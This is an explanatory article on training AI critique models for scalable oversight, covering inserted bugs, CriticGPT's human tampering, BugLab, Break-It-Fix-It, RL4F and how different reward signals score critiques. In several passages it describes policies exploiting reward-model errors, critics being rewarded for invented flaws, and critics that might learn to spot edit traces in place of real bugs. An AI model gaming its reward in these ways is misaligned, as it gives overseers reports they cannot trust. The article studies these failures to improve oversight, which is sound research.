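# Training critique models with inserted errors and reinforcement learning

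## What a critique model learns and why its training signal is scarce

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it and writes what is wrong with the answer. The text it writes is a critique. A critique usually points to a place in the answer and says what the fault is; many also give a verdict on the whole answer or suggest a change. The question can be a request for code, for a proof or for a summary of an article, and the answer can come from a person, from another model or from the same model a moment earlier. Some systems then pass the critique to a reviser, a model that rewrites the answer after reading it. (Papers also call the reviser a generator, an actor or a fixer.)

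People want critics mostly for oversight. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings are useful only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. As models improve, the mistakes that remain are subtler and raters miss more of them, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls a fundamental limitation of the method. Coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Scalable oversight is the effort to help people judge work they cannot easily check, and a critic is one of the simplest tools proposed for it.

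In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assume that confirming a bug is easier than finding one, though they acknowledge that this isn't true for some tasks. For example, to check an answer about how to solve climate change, a person may have to settle complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

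### A function with two flaws

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that averages the positive numbers in a list and ignores the rest. The model writes a version that collects the positive numbers, adds them up and divides by how many there are. Somebody then edits the last line so that it divides by the length of the whole list:

```
def average_positive(numbers):
    positives = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
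    return sum(positives) / len(numbers)
```

For [2, 4, -6], the function now returns 6 / 3 = 2 instead of the correct 6 / 2 = 3. The wrong divisor is an inserted error, which is a flaw that a person or program deliberately puts into an answer so that its location and nature are known.

The function also has a flaw that nobody inserted. It doesn't handle lists with no positive numbers, such as [-1, -5]. The model's original version would have crashed on this list with a division by zero, while the edited version returns 0, as if that were the average. This is a natural error, one that a model or a person makes while trying to answer correctly.

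Now take three critiques of the edited function.

- Critique A points out that the function divides by the length of the whole list and should divide by the number of positive numbers.
- Critique B misses the divisor but notes, correctly, that a list with no positive numbers needs handling.
- Critique C claims that the function deletes the negative numbers from the caller's own list. It does no such thing: the second line builds a new list and leaves the old one alone.

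Writing Critique A takes more than discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination requires only a bare verdict, such as "The generated solution is incorrect", an example from *Critique-GRPO* (2025). If half the answers in a set are wrong, random guessing will get about half the verdicts right, but it won't produce a critique that names the divisor. Even a model that discriminates better than chance may not have found any flaws. Saunders and colleagues suspected that a model judging summaries might recognize from the writing style which worker had written each one, and mark down the workers whose summaries tended to have flaws. *Critique-RL* (2025) accordingly treats discrimination and helpful feedback as separate training targets.

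### The usual training methods

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on examples of a task done well. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) of the example. For a critic, an example consists of a question, an answer and a critique written by a person. Saunders and colleagues trained their models this way, computing the training loss only on the person's text. They point out that a model trained to imitate people like this is unlikely to write a critique that no human labeler would have written.

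A reward model supplies a score where fine-tuning supplies an example. Developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask people which of the two is better, and train a language model to give each output a single number r, higher for the one people chose. The standard loss for a pair, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

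where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its value is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice: 50% if the two scores are equal, about 88% if the chosen output leads by 2. A critique reward model is the same thing with critiques in place of answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three steps. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons of outputs, and then train the first model to generate outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, optimizing for its scores too much leads the first model to exploit its errors. Most RLHF methods therefore add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

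The shift itself usually comes from a policy-gradient method, whose basic update has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, a for a token it produced and s for the text before that token. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely, and Ψ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. To reduce the variance of the updates, most methods set Ψ to the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the model's average reward. If the baseline is 0.7, Ψ is 0.3 for the tokens of a critique that gets a reward of 1 and -0.7 for those of a critique that gets 0.

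The word "critic" can cause confusion here because reinforcement learning researchers also use it for the value network, a second model that reads the unfinished text and predicts the reward to come. Many systems get the baseline from this network. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), for instance, uses "critic" and "value function" interchangeably, and its critic outputs a number at each token, not a written critique. A team that trains a critique writer with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a common policy-gradient algorithm) will normally have both kinds of critic in the same run, although newer algorithms such as GRPO don't use a value network.

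### Why good labels for critiques are hard to get

All of these methods need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. This is easy for arithmetic. The sum of 505,579 and 900,050 is 1,405,629, so a program can mark 1,505,629 as wrong. Saunders and colleagues could also grade critiques of such sums automatically, because they limited each critique to naming one wrong digit and its correct value (here, the sixth digit from the right should be 4). Outside toy tasks like this, a critique is free text about flaws that nobody has listed, so there is no answer key to check it against.

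Human judgement is the obvious substitute, but raters can't always tell whether a critique is complete or correct. A rater who has not noticed the wrong divisor cannot mark Critique B down for missing it, and one who doesn't know Python well may not be able to say whether Critique C is right about the caller's list. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, gives both problems as reasons against training critics only on unmodified model answers. It adds that style sways preferences and that many answers contain no severe flaw, so critiques of them teach a critic little.

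The raters in the 2022 study agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed about as often when comparing answers. This is slight evidence against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than the work itself, though agreement is only a rough proxy for accuracy and the summaries were not very hard to judge. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

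One could pay experts to write the missing lists of flaws, but the work is slow. Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues took a median of around fifty minutes to critique a single piece of code. Collecting natural errors that people have already reported is cheaper, but the sample is skewed because it includes only errors that someone caught. The same team found that the reported bugs in their data were easier to catch and less severe than the ones people had inserted. Inserting errors is appealing because whoever inserts a flaw can write down the answer key at the same time. The risk is that a critic trained on inserted flaws learns to find those without getting better at finding natural ones.

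### Recall and precision

A useful training signal has to reward both recall, the share of the real flaws that a critique finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures precision by splitting a critique into the smallest claims that make sense on their own and counting the fraction that are factual. For recall, it splits a reference critique, an ideal list of what is wrong, in the same way and counts the fraction of its claims that the critique under test covers.

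If the averaging function has exactly two flaws, Critiques A and B each have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and Critique C scores 0 on both.

Sun and colleagues note that reference answers and critiques are generally unavailable because they take so much human effort, so they had GPT-4 write them. A reference answer helped even with judging single claims. GPT-4 correctly classified 88% of the claims in model-written critiques when it had an answer prepared in advance, but only 81% when it had to work out the answer and judge the claim in one step.

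Some benchmarks use the same two words to measure something different, the accuracy of verdicts. *CriticBench* (2024) defines precision as the share of the answers a model calls wrong that really are wrong. Critique C with the verdict "incorrect" attached would count as a success on that measure, because the function is incorrect, though not for the reasons the critique gives.

Recall and precision pull against each other. A critique that made all three claims about the averaging function would find both flaws, for a recall of 1, at a precision of two thirds. The usual way to combine the two figures is their harmonic mean, called F1, which comes to 0.80 for this padded critique and 0.67 for Critique A alone. So F1 favours the critique with the invented flaw in it. Whether that is the right ranking depends on what a false alarm costs. For a code reviewer that engineers use every day, Trębacz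 and colleagues weigh what a true finding saves (S) against the cost of checking it (V) and the damage a false alarm does (F). If p is the chance that the finding is true, its expected worth is

$$p\,S - V - (1 - p)\,F$$

In a hypothetical case where a true finding saves an hour, checking each finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more, a finding is worth reporting if its chance of being true is above roughly 21%. If a true finding saves only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in the reviewer they deployed for the sake of the engineers' trust. They accept more false alarms from the automatic checks that score code during training, because a missed error matters more there.

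### How three signals would score the critiques

Most of the training signals researchers have tried measure whether a critique names the inserted error, whether a rater prefers it, whether the code passes its tests after a reviser acts on the critique, or some mixture of these. The scores below assume that every test list contains at least one positive number and that the reviser makes only the changes requested in the critique.

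| Critique | Names the inserted error | Rater's preference | Revised code passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong divisor) | 1 | Probably first | 1 |
| B (no positive numbers) | 0 | Probably second | 0 |
| C (invented deletion) | 0 | Last, if the rater checks the claim | 0 |

Checking whether a critique mentions the inserted error takes little effort and leaves little room for disagreement. However, it measures only recall on a single flaw. It gives the true Critique B the same zero as the false Critique C, and it would give full marks to a version of Critique A with ten invented flaws added.

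A rater can give Critique B credit and penalize padding. But the ranking in the table is only as reliable as the rater's understanding of the code, and a rater might well prefer a fluent, confident Critique C to a terse Critique B. A description of a known bug helps. McAleese and colleagues found that raters who had one agreed more often on which critique was better.

The third signal requires tests, but no rater or list of flaws. *RefCritic* (2025) combines this kind of reward with one for correct verdicts. This kind of reward depends on what another model does with the critique, so a reviser acting on Critique C may spot the wrong divisor by itself, and Critique C then earns full reward even though the flaw it describes is invented. The reward depends just as much on the choice of tests. If they included [-1, -5], with a rule that the function should return nothing for such a list, Critique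 A's reward would also drop to zero, because the reviser would correct the divisor as told and the function would then divide zero by zero and crash. Only a critique that raised both the divisor and the missing case would earn a reward.

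## First attempts, 2021 to 2023: bugs made by programs, human-written critiques and rewarded corrections

Long before language models could write useful critiques, software engineers used programs to insert errors into code. In this technique, called mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code to check whether the tests detect them. In 2021 two research groups used similar changes to train neural networks to find or repair bugs. Their systems produced repairs rather than written critiques, but both groups measured how well training on inserted errors carried over to natural ones.

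### Bugs made by programs

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, a system that trains two models against each other. The selector takes a function and picks one small edit from a fixed list: using a different variable, swapping two arguments of a call, changing an operator, or changing a simple constant such as 1 or True. The detector reads the result and has to locate and reverse the edit, or report that there is no bug. The wrong divisor in the averaging function is an edit of the first kind, since it puts `numbers` where `positives` should be.

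Ideally the detector would practise on the hardest possible edit to each function. Trying them all is too slow, because the functions in one of the team's test sets allowed about 130 edits on average, so the selector learns to guess which ones are hard. It samples five edits per function, and the detector trains on the five edited versions and the original. The edit that gave the detector the most trouble then becomes a training example for the selector, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, the two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

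$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\ell,\rho)\sim S_\phi(s)}\left[\mathcal{L}_\theta\left(s[\rho]_\ell,\,(\ell,\rho^{-1})\right)\right]$$

Here s is a function from the codebase, and the selector S, with weights φ, chooses an edit ρ and the location ℓ for it. The loss L is large when the detector, with weights θ, is given the edited code and fails to predict ℓ and the edit that reverses ρ.

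The team tested the detector on functions with randomly inserted bugs and on 2,374 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in public Python packages. The team filtered the second set by hand to match the edits on the menu. The best detector gave the right place and repair for about 70% of the random bugs and 26% of the real ones. The menu covers every bug in both sets, so unfamiliar kinds of edit can't explain the drop. Finding the bug was the harder part. The detector located 81% of the random bugs and 34% of the real ones. Given the right place, it chose the right repair for 85% of the random bugs and 72% of the real ones.

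Training on harder bugs helped only a little. The detector solved 24.2% of the real bugs when trained with the learned selector, compared with 21.2% when trained with a selector that chose edits at random. The 26% figure also relies on harmless rewrites, such as renaming variables, which add variety to the training code. Allamanis and colleagues concluded that the learned selector made bugs that were hard to find but not necessarily realistic. Swapped arguments accounted for 24% of its bugs but only 12% of the real ones, while wrong comparison operators accounted for 7% of its bugs and 17% of the real ones.

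False alarms were a bigger problem. When the team checked 1,000 of the detector's warnings about popular packages, only 19 turned out to be real bugs. They traced some of the false alarms to the training data. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns the position of y in x, or -1 if y isn't there, so checking that the result equals -1 is equivalent to checking that it is at most -1. BugLab didn't confirm that an edit had broken the code, so the selector could swap one check for the other and count the swap as a bug, and the detector learned from such examples to report harmless code.

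Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, had such a confirmation because they worked only on errors that a parser or compiler can detect, such as an unclosed bracket. (They call the parser the "critic", a third use of the word.) They first trained a fixer, a model that rewrites broken code, on working Python in which a program had randomly dropped, added or replaced one to three tokens. The fixer repaired 62% of about 15,000 broken snippets from GitHub. Further training on random errors raised this only to about 63%.

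The two then ran a four-step loop:

1. The fixer attempts to repair real broken code, and the parser rejects every attempt that still has an error.
2. A second model, the breaker, trains on the successful pairs in reverse, so it learns to turn working code into code that is broken the way people break it.
3. The breaker damages more working code, and the parser rejects any result that is still valid.
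4. The fixer trains on the pairs from both sources.

After two rounds, the fixer repaired 90.5% of the test snippets. The fixer for C programs written by students improved less, from 66.1% to 71.7%, perhaps because it was first trained on errors designed by hand to look like common mistakes.

Random errors are poor substitutes for human ones, even within the same category. In the GitHub data, people left out brackets about ten times as often inside nested expressions as elsewhere, whereas random deletion removes brackets regardless of where they are. Repairing an indentation error may require two matching changes, which random edits almost never produce together. The fixer's success rate on indentation errors rose from 39% to 86%.

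Most of the improvement came from the real broken code. A fixer trained only on its own verified repairs, without a breaker, reached 88.6%. The breaker helped more when real errors were scarce. With a tenth of the broken snippets, the full loop reached 86.7%, compared with 78.5% without the breaker. Removing the parser's checks from the full loop lowered its result to 84.0%. A learned error inserter can therefore supplement a small set of natural errors, but it needs some natural errors to imitate and a way to confirm that the errors it inserts are real.

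However, a parser checks only whether code is grammatical, so it would accept the averaging function with both of its flaws. It also can't check whether a repair preserves what the programmer meant, so Yasunaga and Liang accepted only repairs that changed fewer than five tokens. In 2025, self-play systems built on language models again paired one model that breaks answers with another that finds the errors.

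### Critiques written by people

A parser can't check a summary, so Saunders and colleagues collected their data from people, in three rounds. In the first, contractors read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, wrote questions about particular aspects of it ("Summarize the story's setting") and answered them in up to a paragraph. In the second, contractors critiqued summaries written by a model trained on these examples. Each critique had to identify one specific problem, not just say "This answer could be better", and each got a severity rating from minor to critical. In the third, contractors judged model-written critiques and marked the ones that pointed out a real shortcoming.

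The training set for this task held 15,277 human critiques and 41,724 judgements of model critiques. The team used no reinforcement learning. They trained a single model jointly to write summaries, judge them, critique them, judge the critiques and revise the summaries, reasoning that a shared model would give the critic access to whatever the summary writer had learned.

The contractors also wrote some deliberately misleading summaries. The team asked for severe flaws that would be clearly wrong once noticed but would take a long time to find. A summary might contradict something the passage only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The writer of each misleading summary also wrote a critique identifying the flaw they had inserted.

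The team used the misleading summaries to test whether a critic helps people. Contractors looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged the contractors' other critiques, and considered valid 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it. So the contractors weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

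Assistance also made a difference in the search for natural errors. Contractors found something to criticize in 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and in 78% with assistance. This evidence is weaker because those summaries had no answer key. Most of the additional critiques were about minor problems, and the team acknowledged that some were nit-picking.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models could explain every flaw they could detect. If a model can detect that a summary is poor but can't explain why, its critiques give a human rater little help. The team chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. In the first, the model scored each answer for whether it contained flaws, and the answer with the better score won. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was,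 and the answer with the milder problem won. The discrimination-critique gap is how much better the answers picked by the first method are than those picked by the second.

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as the models grew. It was also positive for a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values to satisfy a formula. It was negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques worked better than scores. The team suspected that the measurement favoured critiques on these two tasks. A program with access to the right answers threw out every invalid critique, so the critic could guess at flaws without penalty, while the scores had no such check.

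Some of a positive gap may come from the model recognizing a careless worker's style, rather than from flaws it detects but doesn't mention. Better critique training wouldn't close that part of the gap.

Sampling more critiques didn't close the gap either. In a test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the team generated several critiques of each summary and had the model score how helpful each critique was. They then picked the summary whose top critique scored lower. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the accuracy of the direct flaw score. The team suggested that this might be because the helpfulness score favoured nit-picks over severe problems.

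The larger difficulty was that the team could measure critiques only against contractors' opinions, except on the misleading summaries and the toy tasks. McAleese and colleagues built on this design two years later, adding reinforcement learning and drawing most of their training data from answers with inserted bugs.

### Rewarding the correction

Another way to train a critic is to reward it based on the revision that follows its critique. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) did this with a critic of 770 million parameters (adjustable weights) and a reviser more than 200 times its size, OpenAI's GPT-3. It trained the critic but left GPT-3 unchanged, so that the method would work with large models that are costly or impossible for outsiders to fine-tune.

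The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, in which it read a question and GPT-3's first answer and wrote a critique, and GPT-3 revised its answer. The critic's reward was the similarity between the revised answer and a reference answer, as measured by a program. This reward requires a reference answer for every training question.

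The team tried three tasks. One used the summaries and critiques from the 2022 study. Another was planning everyday activities, such as riding a bus, with only 253 training examples. For both, the reward was an average of three ROUGE scores, which count the single words, word pairs and longer word sequences that a text shares with a reference. The third task was putting a list of words in alphabetical order, where the reward was

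$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word edits needed to reach the correct list}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

If the correct list has four words and the revision omits one of them, the reward is 1 - 1/4 = 0.75.

The scores below are for GPT-3's revised answers. The first two columns give ROUGE-1 (the single-word score) out of 100, and the last gives the percentage of lists sorted perfectly.

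| What GPT-3 received | Planning | Summaries | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction "Improve the answer." | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| Critique after supervised training | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9 |
| Critique after reinforcement learning | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| Reference critique | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved on supervised training in all three tasks. The gain of 2.7 points in planning looks real, though the test had only 169 examples and the supervised scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs. The reference critiques did much better than either method, which shows that GPT-3 could use good criticism.

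In sorting, GPT-3's first attempts were already right 63.7% of the time. The supervised critic had made the results much worse, so the 27-point gain from reinforcement learning mostly undid that damage. The final critic scored 0.2 points higher than a bare instruction to improve the answer, or about two more correct lists in a thousand. It did somewhat better when GPT-3 revised its answers several times, leading to as many as seven more correct lists, while the bare instruction sometimes caused GPT-3 to scramble lists that were already right.

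The supervised sorting critic did badly because it had learned from inserted errors. A program had made its training examples by removing, replacing, repeating, adding or moving one word in a correct list. GPT-3's own attempts sometimes contained several errors, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic errors didn't necessarily resemble GPT-3's. The reinforcement learning stage used GPT-3's real attempts, so it's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new reward and how much from training on natural errors.

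GPT-3 also didn't always act on a good critique. In one sorting example, the critic correctly reported that "injustice" had replaced "unjust", but GPT-3 left the list unchanged. Training would give that critique no more reward than a useless one that led to the same list. Scoring by word overlap can also reward a revision that is still wrong. CTRL, a method from February 2025, applied the correction reward to code, where tests can check the revised answer.

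The reward did not require the critiques to be true or even readable. Akyürek and colleagues found that nearly all the critiques for planning and sorting were grammatical, but those for summaries were often repetitive or generic. One read that the answer "is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed". The team scored only the revised answers, so their results don't show how many of the reported flaws were real.

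## Human tampering, 2024: how OpenAI's contractors inserted errors on purpose

Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries to test whether a critic was useful. In June 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT project used the same idea in training. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described what they had done. This procedure is called tampering. Its main product is the description of the inserted bug, which people can use as a reference when grading any critique of that code.

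### From a ChatGPT answer to a reference bug

McAleese and colleagues collected the data in five steps.

1. The team drew on the questions and responses that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. They kept a response if at least half of its lines were Python, treated the largest block of code as the answer and threw away the text around it.
2. A contractor edited the code to introduce one or more subtle bugs.
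3. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation, phrased as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
4. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
5. The same contractor compared several critiques of the edited code, one of which consisted of their own bug descriptions.

For the wrong divisor in the averaging function, the explanation might read, "This divides by the length of the whole list, so zeros and negative numbers lower the average. Divide by the number of positive values." If the critic identifies the divisor in two attempts but flags something else in the third, the bug passes because the critic missed it once.

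The person who inserted the bug also does step 5 because, as OpenAI explained when announcing CriticGPT, they can easily tell whether a critique caught it. Other people often can't, and contractors who reviewed tampered code without help found far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance) and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

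A drawback of having contractors rate their own descriptions is that they typically rated them higher than independent raters did. The rating form didn't show who or what had written each critique, but the contractors presumably recognized their own words.

### The one-in-three rule

Without a check, contractors might insert bugs that any critic would catch, and a critic learns little from such bugs. Step 4 is meant to prevent this, although the team didn't strictly enforce it.

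Even a strict version would be a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability

$$1 - q^3$$

The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one that it catches 99% of the time passes 3% of the time.

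That can still change a collection a great deal. Suppose the critic would catch half of the contractors' bugs 95% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time. After strict filtering, about 86% of the remaining bugs would come from the harder half. McAleese and colleagues report that the adversarial check made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. They don't say what share of the bugs met the rule.

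During data collection, the team twice replaced the critic used in the check. Much of the training data was checked against ChatGPT, and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT. The contractors were therefore doing slowly, by hand, what BugLab's selector did automatically. Like the selector, the one-in-three rule favours bugs that critics miss, whether or not they are realistic, and a contrived bug may pass more easily than a typical one.

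The rule also complicates comparisons between critics, because the team held back some of the tampered answers as a test set. A bug that ChatGPT missed during the check is probably harder than average for ChatGPT to find, which puts it at a disadvantage in the test. The same is true of CriticGPT and the bugs its early version missed. The published results don't separate the test bugs by which critic screened them. The comparison with unaided people is more reliable, because the screening made the test harder for the models and they still found more bugs than people did.

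### Four reasons for tampering

Tampering is an optional first step in the training pipeline. McAleese and colleagues had four reasons not to rely only on untampered answers: stylistic bias, claims that raters can't verify, omissions that raters don't notice, and a shortage of severe flaws. Tampering addresses some of these problems much better than others.

A reference bug helps counter stylistic bias by giving the rater a factual question to answer, which is whether the critique pointed out that bug. Contractors agreed with each other much more on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or made up a problem. But tampering doesn't remove the influence of style, because the critique reward model learned from the overall ranking, where conciseness and general helpfulness also count.

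Tampering helps raters least with claims they can't verify, because a reference bug only lets them check claims about that bug. A contractor who inserted the wrong divisor still has to work out whether Critique C is right about the caller's list, though this may be easier for them than for a stranger because they have just edited the code.

Even the research team's own examples show how hard it can be to tell real bugs from hallucinated ones. In one, CriticGPT made two specific complaints about a function that encrypts text, one about the choice between two similarly named libraries and the other about a skipped integrity check. The caption says only that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug.

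The argument is strongest for omissions. A contractor who inserted a bug knows it is there, so they can mark down a fluent critique that never mentions it. This holds only for the inserted bug. Contractors also had to say on the form whether the critique had missed any other clear and severe problems, and for that they had to read the code.

Tampering also eases the shortage of severe flaws by putting a bug in every edited answer. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, even though training on tampered answers could have taught it to expect a bug everywhere and invent one when it found none. McAleese and colleagues still describe its absolute rate of invented problems as quite high.

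The team preferred tampering to using a collection of existing bugs, which would also supply known flaws, because tampering keeps the rest of the code close to what a model writes. But people write the inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues concede that these differ considerably from the errors models make by themselves.

In the only direct test, critics trained without any tampered answers did much worse on both inserted and previously reported bugs, as evaluated by GPT-4. This is good evidence that the tampered data helped, but it can't show which of the four reasons was responsible.

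### Can a model tell that someone has tampered?

If people leave traces when they insert errors into code, such as different spacing or a comment that no longer matches the line below it, a critic trained on that code could learn to spot the edit instead of the bug. It would then do well on tampered code but get no better at finding bugs in unedited code.

To check for this, the team trained discriminators, which here are language models that read a piece of code and output the probability p that it is good. They trained them on pairs of good and bad code by minimizing the log-loss,

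$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where y is 1 for good code and 0 for bad code. The loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. A discriminator that gives tampered code a 60% chance of being good has a loss of 0.9, and one that gives it a 99% chance has a loss of 4.6. The team wanted the discriminators to be as strong as possible, so they added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and tuned the mix for the task of telling tampered code from untouched code.

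Small models struggled with this task, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, so contractors probably left no obvious traces of their tampering. A small model should have noticed such traces, since spotting an odd comment takes much less ability than understanding a program.

Larger discriminators did better, but their accuracy alone can't show whether they had found the bugs or subtler traces of editing. The test also compared tampered code with good code, so it is weak evidence about whether the inserted bugs look like natural ones. Training a discriminator to separate inserted bugs from natural ones would test that more directly.

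McAleese and colleagues also used the discriminators to look for the discrimination-critique gap that Saunders and colleagues had measured, where a model detects flaws it can't point out. They found many cases of the opposite. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to later work.

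The 54% figure comes from cases chosen because the discriminator had failed on them, so any other method with partly independent mistakes would look good there. The paper doesn't report how often the discriminator was right about code in which the critic had missed the bug, which would be just as informative. The two models also have different tasks. A discriminator has to give one number, while a critic can raise several complaints and succeed if one of them is the inserted bug. In the CriticGPT experiments, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain invented problems.

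Still, the finding rules out the simple explanation that a critic first detects a problem and then describes it. If critiques depended on a judgement like the discriminator's, the critics should have missed nearly all of these bugs. Writing a critique may itself help a model find the flaw, because it has to quote particular lines and comment on them, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What the bugs cost

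McAleese and colleagues don't report how many items the training data contains. They do report the total and average lengths, in tokens, of the questions, answers and critiques, with separate figures for answers that contractors had tampered with and answers left unmodified. Dividing each total by the matching average gives a rough count.

| Training data | Unmodified | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 528,000 / 92.45 ≈ 5,700 | 798,900 / 109.58 ≈ 7,300 |
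| Answers | 1.8 million / 313.41 ≈ 5,700 | 2.9 million / 395.80 ≈ 7,300 |
| Critiques by models | 5.2 million / 225.55 ≈ 23,100 | 6.8 million / 310.36 ≈ 21,900 |
| Critiques by people | none | 916,000 / 125.89 ≈ 7,300 |

The counts match the procedure. Each tampered answer has about three model critiques and one human critique, and contractors compared three model critiques with one made from their own descriptions. Each unmodified answer has about four model critiques, which again makes four to compare. There may be more than 7,300 bugs, because some answers contained more than one. There may be fewer distinct questions, if some appear more than once.

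On this estimate, tampered answers make up about 56% of all answers and about 60% of total tokens. McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from tampering, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

The contractors who did this work came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. For the rating task, they had to explain their scores in writing, and a more experienced contractor reviewed a random sample of the work (14% of tasks for the median contractor). Contractors could ask questions about the guidelines in a chat channel. Data collection ran for several months and covered many versions and sizes of the models.

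None of these checks confirms that an inserted bug breaks the code. A person who has to explain a bug in writing is much less likely than BugLab to insert a harmless edit, but the published protocol doesn't mention requiring the edited code to fail any tests.

The time per item is missing too. The median of about fifty minutes is for writing a critique, not for tampering. Tampering might be quicker, since the contractor doesn't have to find a flaw, or slower, since they have to understand the code, invent a subtle bug, describe it and try it on a critic. Every ten minutes spent per answer adds about 1,200 hours across 7,300 answers. If tampering and rating together took an hour per answer, the total would be 7,300 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person.

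McAleese and colleagues also don't report what they paid, how many contractors took part or how many tampered answers they discarded. Their cost per usable inserted error is therefore unknown, so it can't serve as a firm baseline for claims that machine-made errors are cheaper by a particular factor.

The tampered answers were mostly short code, averaging about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. Contractors would need more time to understand a program spread over many files well enough to break it subtly, so costs would probably rise with the length of the code.

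### The flaw nobody inserted

In the averaging function, the contractor's description covers the divisor but not the natural error, which is that the code doesn't handle a list with no positive numbers. When the contractor rates critiques of the edited function, the form displays that description. The contractor then rates whether each critique pointed out "the particular problem described just above", from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). Critique A gets a 7, and Critiques B and C both get a 1.

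The edit also makes the natural error harder to notice, because a contractor who tried a list like [-1, -5] would see a 0 instead of a crash and might take it for a sensible answer.

Critique B can still do well on the form's other questions. A contractor who realizes that the missing case matters can rate Critique B well overall and mark down Critique A for leaving out a severe problem. Something like this did happen, since contractors occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own. But it requires the contractor to recognize a flaw they didn't insert, which is the difficulty tampering was supposed to remove. A contractor who is unsure may well call Critique B a nitpick.

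One such rating does little harm, but thousands of them train a critic to look for the kinds of flaws people insert and to overlook the rest. McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this in CriticGPT, which learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. The unmodified answers in the training data could counteract the effect, because their natural errors don't compete with inserted ones. But contractors agreed less about critiques of those answers, so the training signal was noisier.

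Some flaws are also hard to insert. OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, whereas CriticGPT's training focused on errors that someone can point out in one place. For example, a program may fail because neither a function nor its caller checks for an empty list. A check in either would be enough, so neither is wrong by itself. A contractor could create such a bug on purpose, but changing one line and describing the change is much easier.

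### Medical notes and science questions

In later projects, people inserted errors into material from other fields, mostly to build tests for models. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) has 3,848 clinical texts. Each is either labelled correct or contains one error, which may be a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in care or infectious cause.

Most of the texts come from medical exam questions. Four annotators with medical backgrounds wrote one of the wrong multiple-choice answers into the middle or end of a patient's description as if it were fact. Errors are easy to insert this way because the exam already includes plausible wrong answers. This method yielded 3,360 texts, including the correct versions.

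The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Four medical students inserted errors into half of them by choosing a medical term in each note and replacing it with a similar but distinct one. Software that had no access to the note could suggest replacements, but the student made the final choice.

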